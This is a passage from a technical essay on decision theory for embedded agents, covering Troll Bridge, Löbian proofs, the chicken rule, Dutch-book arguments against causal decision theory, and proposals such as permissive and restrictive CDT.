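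Exploration also doesn't help with traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 forever, the other gives nothing forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Whichever it presses first, it loses everything in one of the two possible worlds, so no learning method can do well in both. Any guarantee of nearly the best achievable reward in every world the agent might be in therefore requires the assumption that there are no traps, or that the agent already knows enough to avoid them. Kim and Lee avoid this assumption by comparing the agent only with what is still achievable given its history. By that standard, an agent that has pressed the wrong button is doing perfectly, because no policy could now earn anything.

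An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the possibility of a trap instead of testing for it. Aryal and colleagues tried this with two slot machines that paid with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the player also occasionally lost 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% were risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

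The agent avoided the trap because its designers had included risky worlds among its hypotheses. The trap was also mild, since a player that lost 1,000 could keep playing. An agent that assumes the worst about an untested action has even less reason to test it than a Bayesian agent does.

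## Troll Bridge, a test that most of these agents fail

Experience cannot correct a false belief about an action the agent never takes. In the stranger case of Troll Bridge, an agent may cross a bridge many times, do well every time, and then stop because it has found a proof that crossing goes badly. Sam Eisenstat discovered the results, and Demski wrote them up in 2019 in *Troll Bridge*. The views described so far differ on whether an agent may reject an action because taking it would show that its own reasoning is unsound.

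### The bridge

An agent wants to get across a river. It can use a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in PA and the troll acts if PA is inconsistent:

| | PA consistent | PA inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
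| Agent takes the stream | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so an onlooker would expect the agent to get 10 by crossing.

The agent is the proof-searching one that looks first for a proof of the best outcome, which the five-and-ten problem does not fool. It checks the bridge before the stream. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U() = −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

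1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. PA easily proves that the stream yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Together with B, this means that PA proves two different payoffs for crossing. PA therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. An impossible premise implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10. This is the first proof the agent looks for, and it crosses if the proof exists. PA can verify all of this, so it proves that the agent crosses.
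5. PA has now proved a contradiction. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then crossing does lead to −10, which is what B states: □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, so the agent takes the stream. Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. Discharging both suppositions before applying the theorem, as in line 6, fixes this.

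Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the refusal itself, since PA cannot prove its own consistency and an agent that needs proofs therefore cannot establish that the bridge is safe.

He compares this to a standard objection to EDT called the smoking lesion. In that puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and the troll act. Like an EDT agent, the proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and working out what follows.

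### Refusing to risk a millionth

An agent that can weigh risks might be expected to cross, as long as it thinks its logic is probably sound. To test this, Demski considers an agent that gives probability zero to anything it can refute and certainty to anything it can prove. It acts as follows:

1. If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is zero, don't cross.
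3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation. If they are equal, don't cross.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1, which never happens if the agent's logic is sound. With B as before, the argument is even shorter:

1. Suppose B is provable. The agent is then certain of it.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. It can't be following rule 3, because it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. So it is following rule 1.
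3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
4. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10, and it takes the stream.

The size of the loss matters only in line 2, where it has to make crossing look worse than the stream. A loss of 0.000001 is enough. If p is the probability that the bridge holds, crossing is worth

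10p − 0.000001 × (1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above about one in ten million. An agent that weighed the risk would cross on almost any reasonable estimate of p. This agent has in effect proved that p is zero, so it gives up 10 to avoid a loss of a millionth.

A reader objected that such arguments seem to depend on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that if an agent crosses by default, one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses for that reason. He added that it would already be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

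Demski also argues that the agent needn't know every logical fact, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Another reader replied that an agent might keep crossing because it had not yet found the proof, so B could be provable without the agent believing it. Demski thought Critch's theorem about limited proof searches could repair the argument, but acknowledged that this requires extra assumptions, since a limited search may miss the relevant proof.

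### From the chicken rule to exploration

If the bridge is safe, it seems that the agent should be able to find this out by exploring. Demski argues that exploration is too similar to the chicken rule for this to help. He connects them through a series of rules:

- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
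- With probability ε, take an action at random.

The proof rule and the probability-zero rule are equivalent for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the sentences it can refute. The threshold ε extends them to unlikely actions, whose conditional expectations are defined but may be unreliable. Random exploration has much the same effect, but the unpredictability comes from outside the agent.

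An agent that crosses to explore isn't acting on a belief that crossing is a good idea, so a troll that punishes dumb reasons should blow up the bridge on exploration rounds too. Suppose B is provable for some round. Then the agent never crosses for the expected payoff, so if it crosses, it is either exploring or inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so B is true, and Löb's theorem applies again.

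According to Demski, the same thing eventually happens to LIDT, the agent that uses a logical inductor's conditional expectations, when it explores and faces a bridge every day. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each day and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then one day it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, because an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves will believe the proof over its experience. Demski left out the proof of this result, and whether the result holds depends on how the inductor treats proved sentences.

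The chicken rule and exploration each guard against spurious proofs, which can mislead agents in problems as simple as the five-and-ten, but agents that use either can fail Troll Bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs much more common than problems like Troll Bridge, so he doesn't think one can simply drop the chicken rule. One would first need another way to block those proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

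### The short proof that started it

Troll Bridge grew out of an attempt to build such a theory from the lengths of proofs. Garrabrant had conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ would happen if φ were true. Eisenstat's reply, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, describes a world where action 2 gives a utility of 5, and action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

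In outline, PA can reason like this:

1. Suppose A() = 1. From the agent's code, PA must prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves A() = 1. It therefore proves U() = 10.
3. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent. So U() = 0.

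PA thus proves that action 1 would yield 0, and does not prove that it would yield anything else. According to the conjecture, 0 is the real consequence. But PA is consistent, so it seems the agent would have received 10 by taking action 1.

Limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols doesn't help. PA can then prove that action 1 would yield 10, by a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n symbols, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The proof that action 1 would yield 0 is far shorter, and its length grows only logarithmically with n.

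Eisenstat attributes the problem to a backward inference in line 1, from the action to the success of the proof search that caused it. Causal models avoid this by cutting an action off from its causes, but Eisenstat observed that logic did not yet have a good equivalent. Troll Bridge has the same backward step, from the agent's crossing to a fault in its logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding the consistency of PA to the premises. From "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1", the world's code gives U() = 10 almost immediately, while a proof of U() = 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. The shorter proof now gives the intuitive answer. The proposal covered only how an outside observer should judge the agent, not how an agent should use the method for its own decisions. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

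Demski thinks proof-length counterfactuals generalize the chicken rule and lead to the same trouble. That is a reason to be wary of *Counterfactual Induction*, which turns proof lengths into prices, though the paper does not test those prices on Troll Bridge.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

Some readers of Demski's post thought the agent was perfectly sane. According to one, it reasons roughly that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up and that it had better not cross. Another reader thought this inference would be right for an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding.

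Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger to force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, so if she made the move, she would be a poor player and would bungle the moves that follow. She therefore rejects a winning move.

A critic answered that a player's skill can vary from day to day, so a foolish-looking move may be evidence that she is having a bad day. Demski accepted this but objected to a circular version of the argument, in which the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly afterwards, and she expects that only because the move looks foolish. The remaining disagreement is whether the Löbian argument is circular in this way.

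For the agent that needs proofs, Demski thought the answer could be no. It can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it never takes risks, so there is an independent reason to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong. There is no such reason for the probabilistic agent, which can take a calculated risk. Only the Löbian argument suggests that crossing would be foolish. This seems right, and the refusal is hard to defend as caution in the version where the loss is a millionth.

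One defender of the agent was willing to accept that it controls whether PA is consistent, because if its code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, then PA is inconsistent. On this view, people who find the agent's reasoning absurd have not taken seriously the possibility that their own logic is inconsistent. Demski objected that the agent is sure of the explosion only because it is sure of it, and that thinking this way leads to poor results. He did not find the idea of controlling PA's consistency absurd in itself.

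Troll Bridge may also simply be too hard, so that no reasonable theory of counterfactuals should have to solve it. Demski takes this seriously and doesn't claim that such situations are common. He uses the problem to find out what a theory of counterfactuals implies, which is difficult to do with realistic cases. But it is hard to call the problem impossible, because the agent has a complete and correct description of its situation and only has to cross the bridge, which would hold if the agent crossed for an ordinary reason.

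### What would count as passing

An ordinary reinforcement learner explores at random but doesn't use proofs about itself. A troll that punishes exploration can keep it off the bridge, because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But if the learner starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses because of that expectation rather than to explore, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The troll could also punish anyone without a record of successful crossings. No learner could then build up such a record, but avoiding a bridge that blows up every time is not irrational.

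In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski used these cases to set out what a solution must do. A real Troll Bridge problem has to make the agent refuse to cross whatever its prior, while leaving the impression that it could cross safely if it chose to. To pass, an agent has to cross while fully respecting logic, which means giving probability 1 to anything it has proved and 0 to anything it has refuted. Reinforcement learners cross safely without meeting this standard. Demski suspects that a very capable reinforcement learner would reason logically somewhere inside, which would raise the question of how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof.

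The troll also has to be fair. A reader suggested a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. This would catch even agents whose counterfactuals do not follow from proofs. Demski answered that such a troll punishes everyone who doesn't reason like EDT. Since EDT agents don't cross, nobody should cross that bridge, which leaves no puzzle. A reason for crossing should count as dumb only if supporters of the agent's own decision theory would agree that it is.

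An earlier attempt, *Passing Troll Bridge*, gets an agent across by loosening its connection to logic. It uses different payoffs, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying put. It concludes that a logical inductor probably learns to refuse if its probabilities jump to 100% as soon as a sentence is proved. The standard inductor has a subtler weakness, which is that betting on a proved sentence carries no risk, so even a trader with very little money can place an enormous bet and outweigh all the other traders. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make the agent believe it and refuse to cross, which is what the Löbian argument needs.

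The proposed fix limits how many shares a trader can buy at once, even in a proved sentence. The market also includes a rich trader, the enforcer, that buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. It spends more as the price falls, up to its whole budget at 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, crossing looks better than the 0.5 for staying put, and the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer tend to lose money, because they sell shares for at most 51 cents and those shares nearly always turn out to be worth a dollar. The Löbian argument fails because a proof that the bridge would explode no longer guarantees that the agent believes it would.

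This solution has gaps. It assumes that proofs about past crossings do not arrive in an order that favors explosions. It also relies on an unproved claim that the enforcer, if it starts rich enough, will very probably stay richer than its opponents. The altered market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit its slowness to accept proofs, but the post argues that it keeps all the properties proved in the original paper. The post calls the construction hacky and predicts that a real solution will not need exploration. Demski later objected to this kind of approach because tightening the connection to logic improves the agent's beliefs but makes the agent fail at the bridge. One would need a principled reason to keep the connection loose here.

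Another suggestion is that the agent should decide to limit how long it thinks about the troll. Demski replied that the agent would need a rule for when to stop. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent may find it before it considers stopping, and an agent that always stops early will often act on poor beliefs. Going back to an earlier state of belief doesn't solve the problem. If the agent erases what it learned, it may make the same mistake again, and if it keeps a warning, it is no longer in its earlier state.

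The results for the other views are less clear. Demski thinks Jessica Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism seems to include the idea that an agent should reason about an action as if it had learned that it would take that action. Almost any theory built on that idea fails Troll Bridge, because a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, combined with the supposition that the agent crosses, implies an explosion. Policy-dependent source code might block the argument, since supposing that the agent crosses then means supposing that it runs a different program. But whether the troll would blow up the bridge depends on why that program crosses, and the view doesn't specify which program to imagine.

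The problem is hard even to state for infra-Bayesian agents, because they are not defined in terms of respecting proofs. Kosoy suggested in 2021 that one could study it with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be. Demski found it plausible that these agents would cross in practice, because they would eventually discard hypotheses that led them to refuse. But this would not explain which step of the Löbian argument a logical reasoner should reject.

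Demski prefers to reject the step from "the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10" to "the agent doesn't cross". This is possible if the agent's counterfactual expectations are separate from its conditional ones, so that a proof can lower the conditional expectation of crossing without lowering the counterfactual one. The agent then needs a reason to trust counterfactual expectations that could disagree with its conditional ones.

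## Must counterfactual expectations agree with conditional ones?

An agent that keeps its counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones can cross the bridge, but the two expectations can then differ for the same action. Eisenstat defended a theory that allows this, but later came to agree with Demski's argument that a bookmaker could take money from any agent whose two expectations differed.

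### Counterfactuals as beliefs of their own

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in a broad sense, which covers any agent that chooses by counterfactual expectations, whether or not these follow physical causes. Demski resisted for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. As he recounts in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he gradually realized that Eisenstat wasn't trying to answer that question. Probability theory requires, for example, that the probabilities of rain and of no rain tomorrow add up to 1, but it leaves open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise set out the few conditions that make counterfactual beliefs coherent and leave most of their content to the agent.

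Demski calls the most minimal version permissive CDT, or PCDT. The agent has beliefs about statements of the form "if B were true, A would be true", written C(A|B). They obey one main axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A

If B turns out to be true, A must be true as well. An agent that believes crossing would yield 10 can test this by crossing. Sjölander builds the same condition, called "consistency", into causal models, which means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. PCDT may have further axioms, as long as they still allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

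The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, but it still experiments when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it.

This blocks the Troll Bridge proof at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10" to "if the agent crosses, it does so for a dumb reason". A PCDT agent can have proved that crossing leads to −10 and still have a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. It then crosses because crossing looks better than the stream. That isn't a dumb reason, so the troll doesn't punish it, and the agent gets 10. PCDT therefore doesn't let us show that "crossing leads to −10" is true if provable, which Löb's theorem requires.

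The result depends on the other axioms. An axiom that turned every provable "if B then A" into a counterfactual would bring the failure back. Demski left open which axioms avoid the failure.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ends up poorer than an EDT agent, but it never pays more for something than it is worth. Its defenders can say that the opaque box was already empty, so taking both boxes was the best it could do. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer on which a CDT agent loses money that it could have kept by declining.

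A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one of them or neither. The day before, she predicted what the agent would do and put $3 in each box that she expected it not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box the agent buys, it contains the money only if the seller was wrong, so buying is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. By the agent's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

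0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The agent buys it. As soon as it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can profit at any accuracy above one half if she chooses a suitable prize. For example, if she is right 60% of the time and puts $2.40 in the boxes, the agent expects to gain at least 20 cents but loses 4 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for 20 cents. The agent cannot bind itself in advance, so on Monday it treats its Tuesday choice as an event to predict. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents, even though it would have lost nothing by refusing on both days.

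This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). Such arguments are a traditional defense of the rules of probability, so it would be odd to accept them for that purpose but dismiss them in this case.

A CDT agent could avoid the loss by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than picking a box directly, and a seller who sees the agent take out a coin can empty both boxes. If the agent is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly. Another fix is to carry out on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but the agent still buys a box when the seller makes only the Tuesday offer.

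A more promising repair gives the agent several probability distributions and has it judge each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. Under one distribution the first box is probably empty, and under another the second box is. The agent therefore buys neither, yet it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the offer is a strong objection to CDT with a single probability distribution, but not to every theory on which the agent takes both boxes.

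### Selling a bet and buying it back

Demski's argument applies to counterfactuals of any kind, not only physical ones. The first version, Demski (2019), *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and is waiting for it in the predicted place. The agent takes each action with probability one half, and its counterfactual expectation gives it an even chance of escaping whatever it does. A bookmaker makes two offers:

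1. While the agent is choosing, it can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. By its counterfactual expectations this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Just after it has acted, and before anything else happens, it can receive 0.5 in exchange for owing 3 if it survives. The agent now treats its action as a known fact and is sure that Death has predicted it. It takes the 0.5.

The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. The agent can foresee the second offer, but this gives it no reason to refuse the first, because the bookmaker will make the second offer either way.

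In 2020 Demski replaced this with a more general argument, in which the bookmaker sells a contract before the decision and buys it back during the decision. In a small Newcomb's problem, for example, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque one holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. If the agent thinks it is 20% likely to take one box and treats the contents as fixed, its counterfactual expectation for taking one box is 0.2 × $10 = $2, while its conditional expectation is $10.

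1. Before the decision, the bookmaker charges $1 for a contract that pays the agent's winnings minus $2 if it takes one box, and nothing otherwise. The agent predicts its own action as it would any other event, so it values the contract at 0.2 × ($10 − $2) = $1.60 and buys it.
2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers 50 cents to buy the contract back. When the agent considers taking one box, it expects to win $2, so the contract would pay nothing. When it considers taking both, the contract is void. It sells in either case.

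The agent has lost 50 cents whatever it does. In general, an agent values such a contract on action a at

P(a) × (the difference between its conditional and counterfactual expectations for a)

and the bookmaker can charge any price below that. The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know. Nor does the agent observe anything between the two offers that could justify a change of mind. Even if it did, it shouldn't buy a contract that it is certain to want to sell at a loss.

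Requiring counterfactual expectations to agree with conditional ones does not by itself make an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. LIDT chooses by conditional expectations, and it still takes both boxes when the predictor knows less about LIDT's choice than LIDT does.

### How far the argument reaches

An agent that is certain it will take both boxes values the contract at zero, so the bookmaker can't sell the contract at a positive price. CDT and EDT disagree only about the value of the other action, so an agent that knows its choice can keep that disagreement without losing money. This seriously limits the argument, because the puzzle about embedded agents is hardest for an agent that has worked out what it will do. Demski replies that realistic agents seldom know for certain what they will do. A logical inductor usually can't tell in advance which action will have the highest expectation.

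A critic pointed out that it matters where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent always chooses to take both boxes and sell the contract, but a random mechanism sometimes makes it take one box and keep the contract. It then collects $8, so its loss isn't certain. Demski agreed that this agent avoids a certain loss, but replied that CDT still advises it to sell in every case. He thinks a decision theory has to give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it.

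The loss also shrinks with the probability of the action. If the agent is 1% likely to take one box, the contract is worth about 10 cents to it. By the traditional standard, any certain loss is irrational, however small. Logical inductors meet a weaker standard, which allows a trader to make a limited total profit. If the chance of taking one box starts at one half and halves every day, the bookmaker can never make more than $10 in total from these contracts. If the chance stays above 1% but never becomes a certainty, the losses can grow without limit. An agent that is rational in this weaker sense may therefore keep counterfactual and conditional expectations that differ for actions it hardly ever takes.

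The argument also assumes that the bets don't change what the agent does. The agent from Alexei and Emmy's world goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it. One reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* gave that agent 0 for going left, −10 for going right and −1,000 for being hit by a ray. A bet that costs 1 and pays 12 for going right undamaged makes going right worth +1. An undamaged agent would now go right, so going right is no longer a sign of damage, and the gap the bookmaker hoped to exploit disappears. Demski's answer is to make the bets too small to change which action is best, which works unless two actions are almost exactly tied.

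A PCDT agent could also avoid the Dutch book by refusing every bet. Its counterfactuals are nearly unconstrained, so it could believe that accepting any bet would cause a catastrophe. Demski acknowledges that he assumes the agent's counterfactuals about the bets themselves are reasonable. Ordinary Dutch book arguments rely on a similar assumption when, for instance, the bettor can vote in the election they are betting on. But a defender of the permissive view could ask what makes a counterfactual reasonable if none of the axioms does.

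### The case for letting them differ

Some philosophers doubt that losing money in a special case shows much. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a case with choices at several times in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases that favor each. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a narrower test, which asks whether an agent gives up money when it could have walked away with no loss.

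They also admit that EDT is inconsistent over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit to taking one, but would take both once it had seen what was in them. They think this inconsistency is easier to defend, because seeing the contents changes what the agent's choice is evidence for. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in their example.

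Neal defends CDT against a related two-stage problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

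| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, a CDT agent bets "right" at the second stage. But each plan that ends with "right" pays $50 less than one of the plans that end with "wrong", whatever the prediction was. A CDT agent that decides one stage at a time therefore follows a plan it would reject if it were choosing among whole plans.

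Neal replies that nobody could set up this problem by ordinary means. An agent that uses CDT to choose between the two "wrong" plans keeps changing its mind, because leaning toward either one makes the other look better. Its final choice is effectively random, so a predictor that relies on statistics about types of people could not be 75% reliable. A predictor that simulated the agent's thoughts could reach that reliability, but the agent would then have to consider that it might be the simulation. Taking one box and betting "right" is then worth nearly $125. It is the only stable plan, and both CDT and EDT recommend it.

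This reply is less effective against the two-box offer. The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, and when she has the code of the program she is selling to, its indecision is as predictable as the rest of its behavior. Simulation doesn't settle the matter either, because if the agent is sure that both it and its simulation will decline, it concludes that both boxes are full, and buying one looks attractive again.

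A different argument for CDT concerns whole populations. Sjölander proves that a population taught CDT does at least as well as one taught EDT if people's models are accurate and their decision theory affects their payoff only through what they do. A seller or predictor who responds to how people decide breaks the second condition, so the theorem does not cover the two-box offer.

It does cover the smoking lesion, where smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. There the average payoff among smokers is lower than the average payoff if everyone smoked. But these are averages over a population, while Demski's requirement concerns one agent's beliefs about itself. In Sjölander's model, the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither CDT nor EDT, because a follower's theory and beliefs fully determine the choice. If the lesion affects neither the theory nor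 the beliefs, an agent that knows it follows one of the theories learns nothing from smoking about whether it has the lesion. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations then agree, as Demski requires.

### A lesson the permissive agent may never learn

Demski's other argument against PCDT is that it can stop an agent from learning. He considers the same small Newcomb's problem, with $10 and $1, played repeatedly. The agent's counterfactuals come from a market like a logical inductor's, with two competing hypotheses. Let P be the probability that the agent takes one box, and let C(U | one box) be the counterfactual expectation of U for taking one box.

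The physical hypothesis treats the contents of the box as fixed:

- C(U | one box) = 10 × P
- C(U | both) = 1 + 10 × P

According to the logical hypothesis, the prediction goes with the choice:

- C(U | one box) = 10
- C(U | both) = 1

If the physical hypothesis starts out dominant, the agent prefers to take both boxes, and would take only one box just to learn something. When the market assigns a probability near 1 to the agent taking both, P is close to 0 and taking both is worth about $1 under either hypothesis. The agent learns almost nothing from the round, because the hypotheses differ only on the value of the action it doesn't take.

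The interesting rounds are those on which the market cannot tell what the agent will do. Let P be one half. The physical hypothesis then values the two actions at $5 and $6, and the logical one at $10 and $1. The agent will receive exactly what the logical hypothesis expects for whichever action it takes, so one would expect traders who believe that hypothesis to make money. But a counterfactual share keeps its value even if the agent does something else, and the physical hypothesis still sets the price of the action not taken:

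| Share | Price before | Price after the agent takes one box | Price after the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What taking one box would pay | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| What taking both would pay | $6 | $11 | $1 |

A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the first share for $5 and sells the second for $6. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 on the first share. But market prices now reflect the view that the $10 was there all along and that taking both boxes would have paid $11, so the trader loses $5 on the second. If the agent takes both, the trader loses $5 on the first share and gains $5 on the second. The trader breaks even either way and never gains influence over the prices.

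Nobody ever sees what the other action would have paid, so nothing corrects the $11. Demski suspected that traders of this kind cannot make a profit, but he had not proved it. He also left open whether they must steadily lose money or can break even.

Eisenstat at one point thought the agent's beliefs were perfectly reasonable. The agent takes one box only when it is experimenting, so it may suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski agrees that learning would be impossible in such a world, but he objects to a learning rule that favors the suspicion forever, because an agent should be able to find out what its actions lead to by trying them.

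Conditional bets would solve the problem. If the market cancels every bet on the action not taken, the trader keeps the $5 gain without an offsetting loss. The logical hypothesis then makes $5 on every such round and soon dominates. However, ordinary conditional bets make an agent fail at Troll Bridge.

### Agreement without derivation

As a compromise, Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in fact, but that the agent should not compute one from the other. He calls the theory he is looking for restrictive CDT (RCDT). It would add constraints to PCDT so that the counterfactual expectations an agent learns approach the conditional ones, at least where the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not force the two to be equal at every moment, and a proof about an action must not automatically change that action's counterfactual expectation.

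Such an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing the bridge might both be 10, leaving no difference for a bookmaker to exploit. The two would differ only within the Löbian argument, which begins by supposing a proof that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition the conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10, so the agent would still cross and the argument fails. There is then no such proof, so nothing lowers the agent's actual conditional expectation.

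This shows that the combination is coherent, but an agent also needs a mechanism that produces it. Demski's most concrete suggestion is a new kind of conditional bet. A logical inductor normally builds a bet on "the bridge holds, given that I cross" out of simpler shares. If a share in "I cross" costs 50 cents and a share in "I cross and the bridge holds" costs 45, the conditional probability is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. After a proof that crossing destroys the bridge, the second share is worthless and the conditional probability drops to zero, even if the agent has crossed safely a thousand times.

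The market could instead trade the conditional bet as a basic contract with its own price. The contract would pay out if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, and the market would refund it if the agent doesn't cross. A proof that crossing leads to disaster would not have to move the price. Traders could still bet on the disaster, but they would make money only if the agent crossed and the disaster happened. The refunds would also let the logical hypothesis win in the repeated Newcomb's problem.

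This is more radical than the usual refusal to define conditional probability by division. Philosophers who refuse usually want to cover conditions with probability zero, and they accept the division rule wherever it gives an answer. The values of Demski's contracts could differ from the rule's answer even in those cases.

The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, since a contract that is always refunded gives no information about an action the agent never takes. Demski doesn't think this brings back the failure at the bridge. An agent that crosses may have done so because of the chicken rule or because the contract's price was high, and a high price is a good reason to cross. The Löbian argument therefore can't be used to prove that the troll acts.

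For about a year, Demski had thought of the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, but he had neither axioms for RCDT nor a market for the new contracts. He recalled that somebody had once worked out something similar for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it, and he suspected that it responded to proofs in the way he wanted to avoid. He also had yet to show that such an agent learns well when its world contains no traps.

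No construction appears to have been published since. Later agents mostly avoid the problem. Those of Meulemans and colleagues use conditional expectations directly, and the boundedly rational inductive agents of 2023 don't estimate the value of actions they don't take. Even if RCDT were completed, an agent using it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, as CDT and EDT agents do.

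## Choosing a whole policy in advance, before observations and before mathematics

An agent that refuses to pay Omega correctly predicts what paying leads to, but after seeing tails it considers only what happens on tails. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) still considers both outcomes of the coin flip, and uses its observation only to determine which part of its policy applies.

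The main argument for this is consistency over time. Before the toss, a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code has a good reason to turn itself into a program that pays. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski regards a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, adds in the 2024 post series *UDT1.01* that if an AI will replace its decision procedure as soon as it can modify itself, its designers have wasted their work on that procedure.

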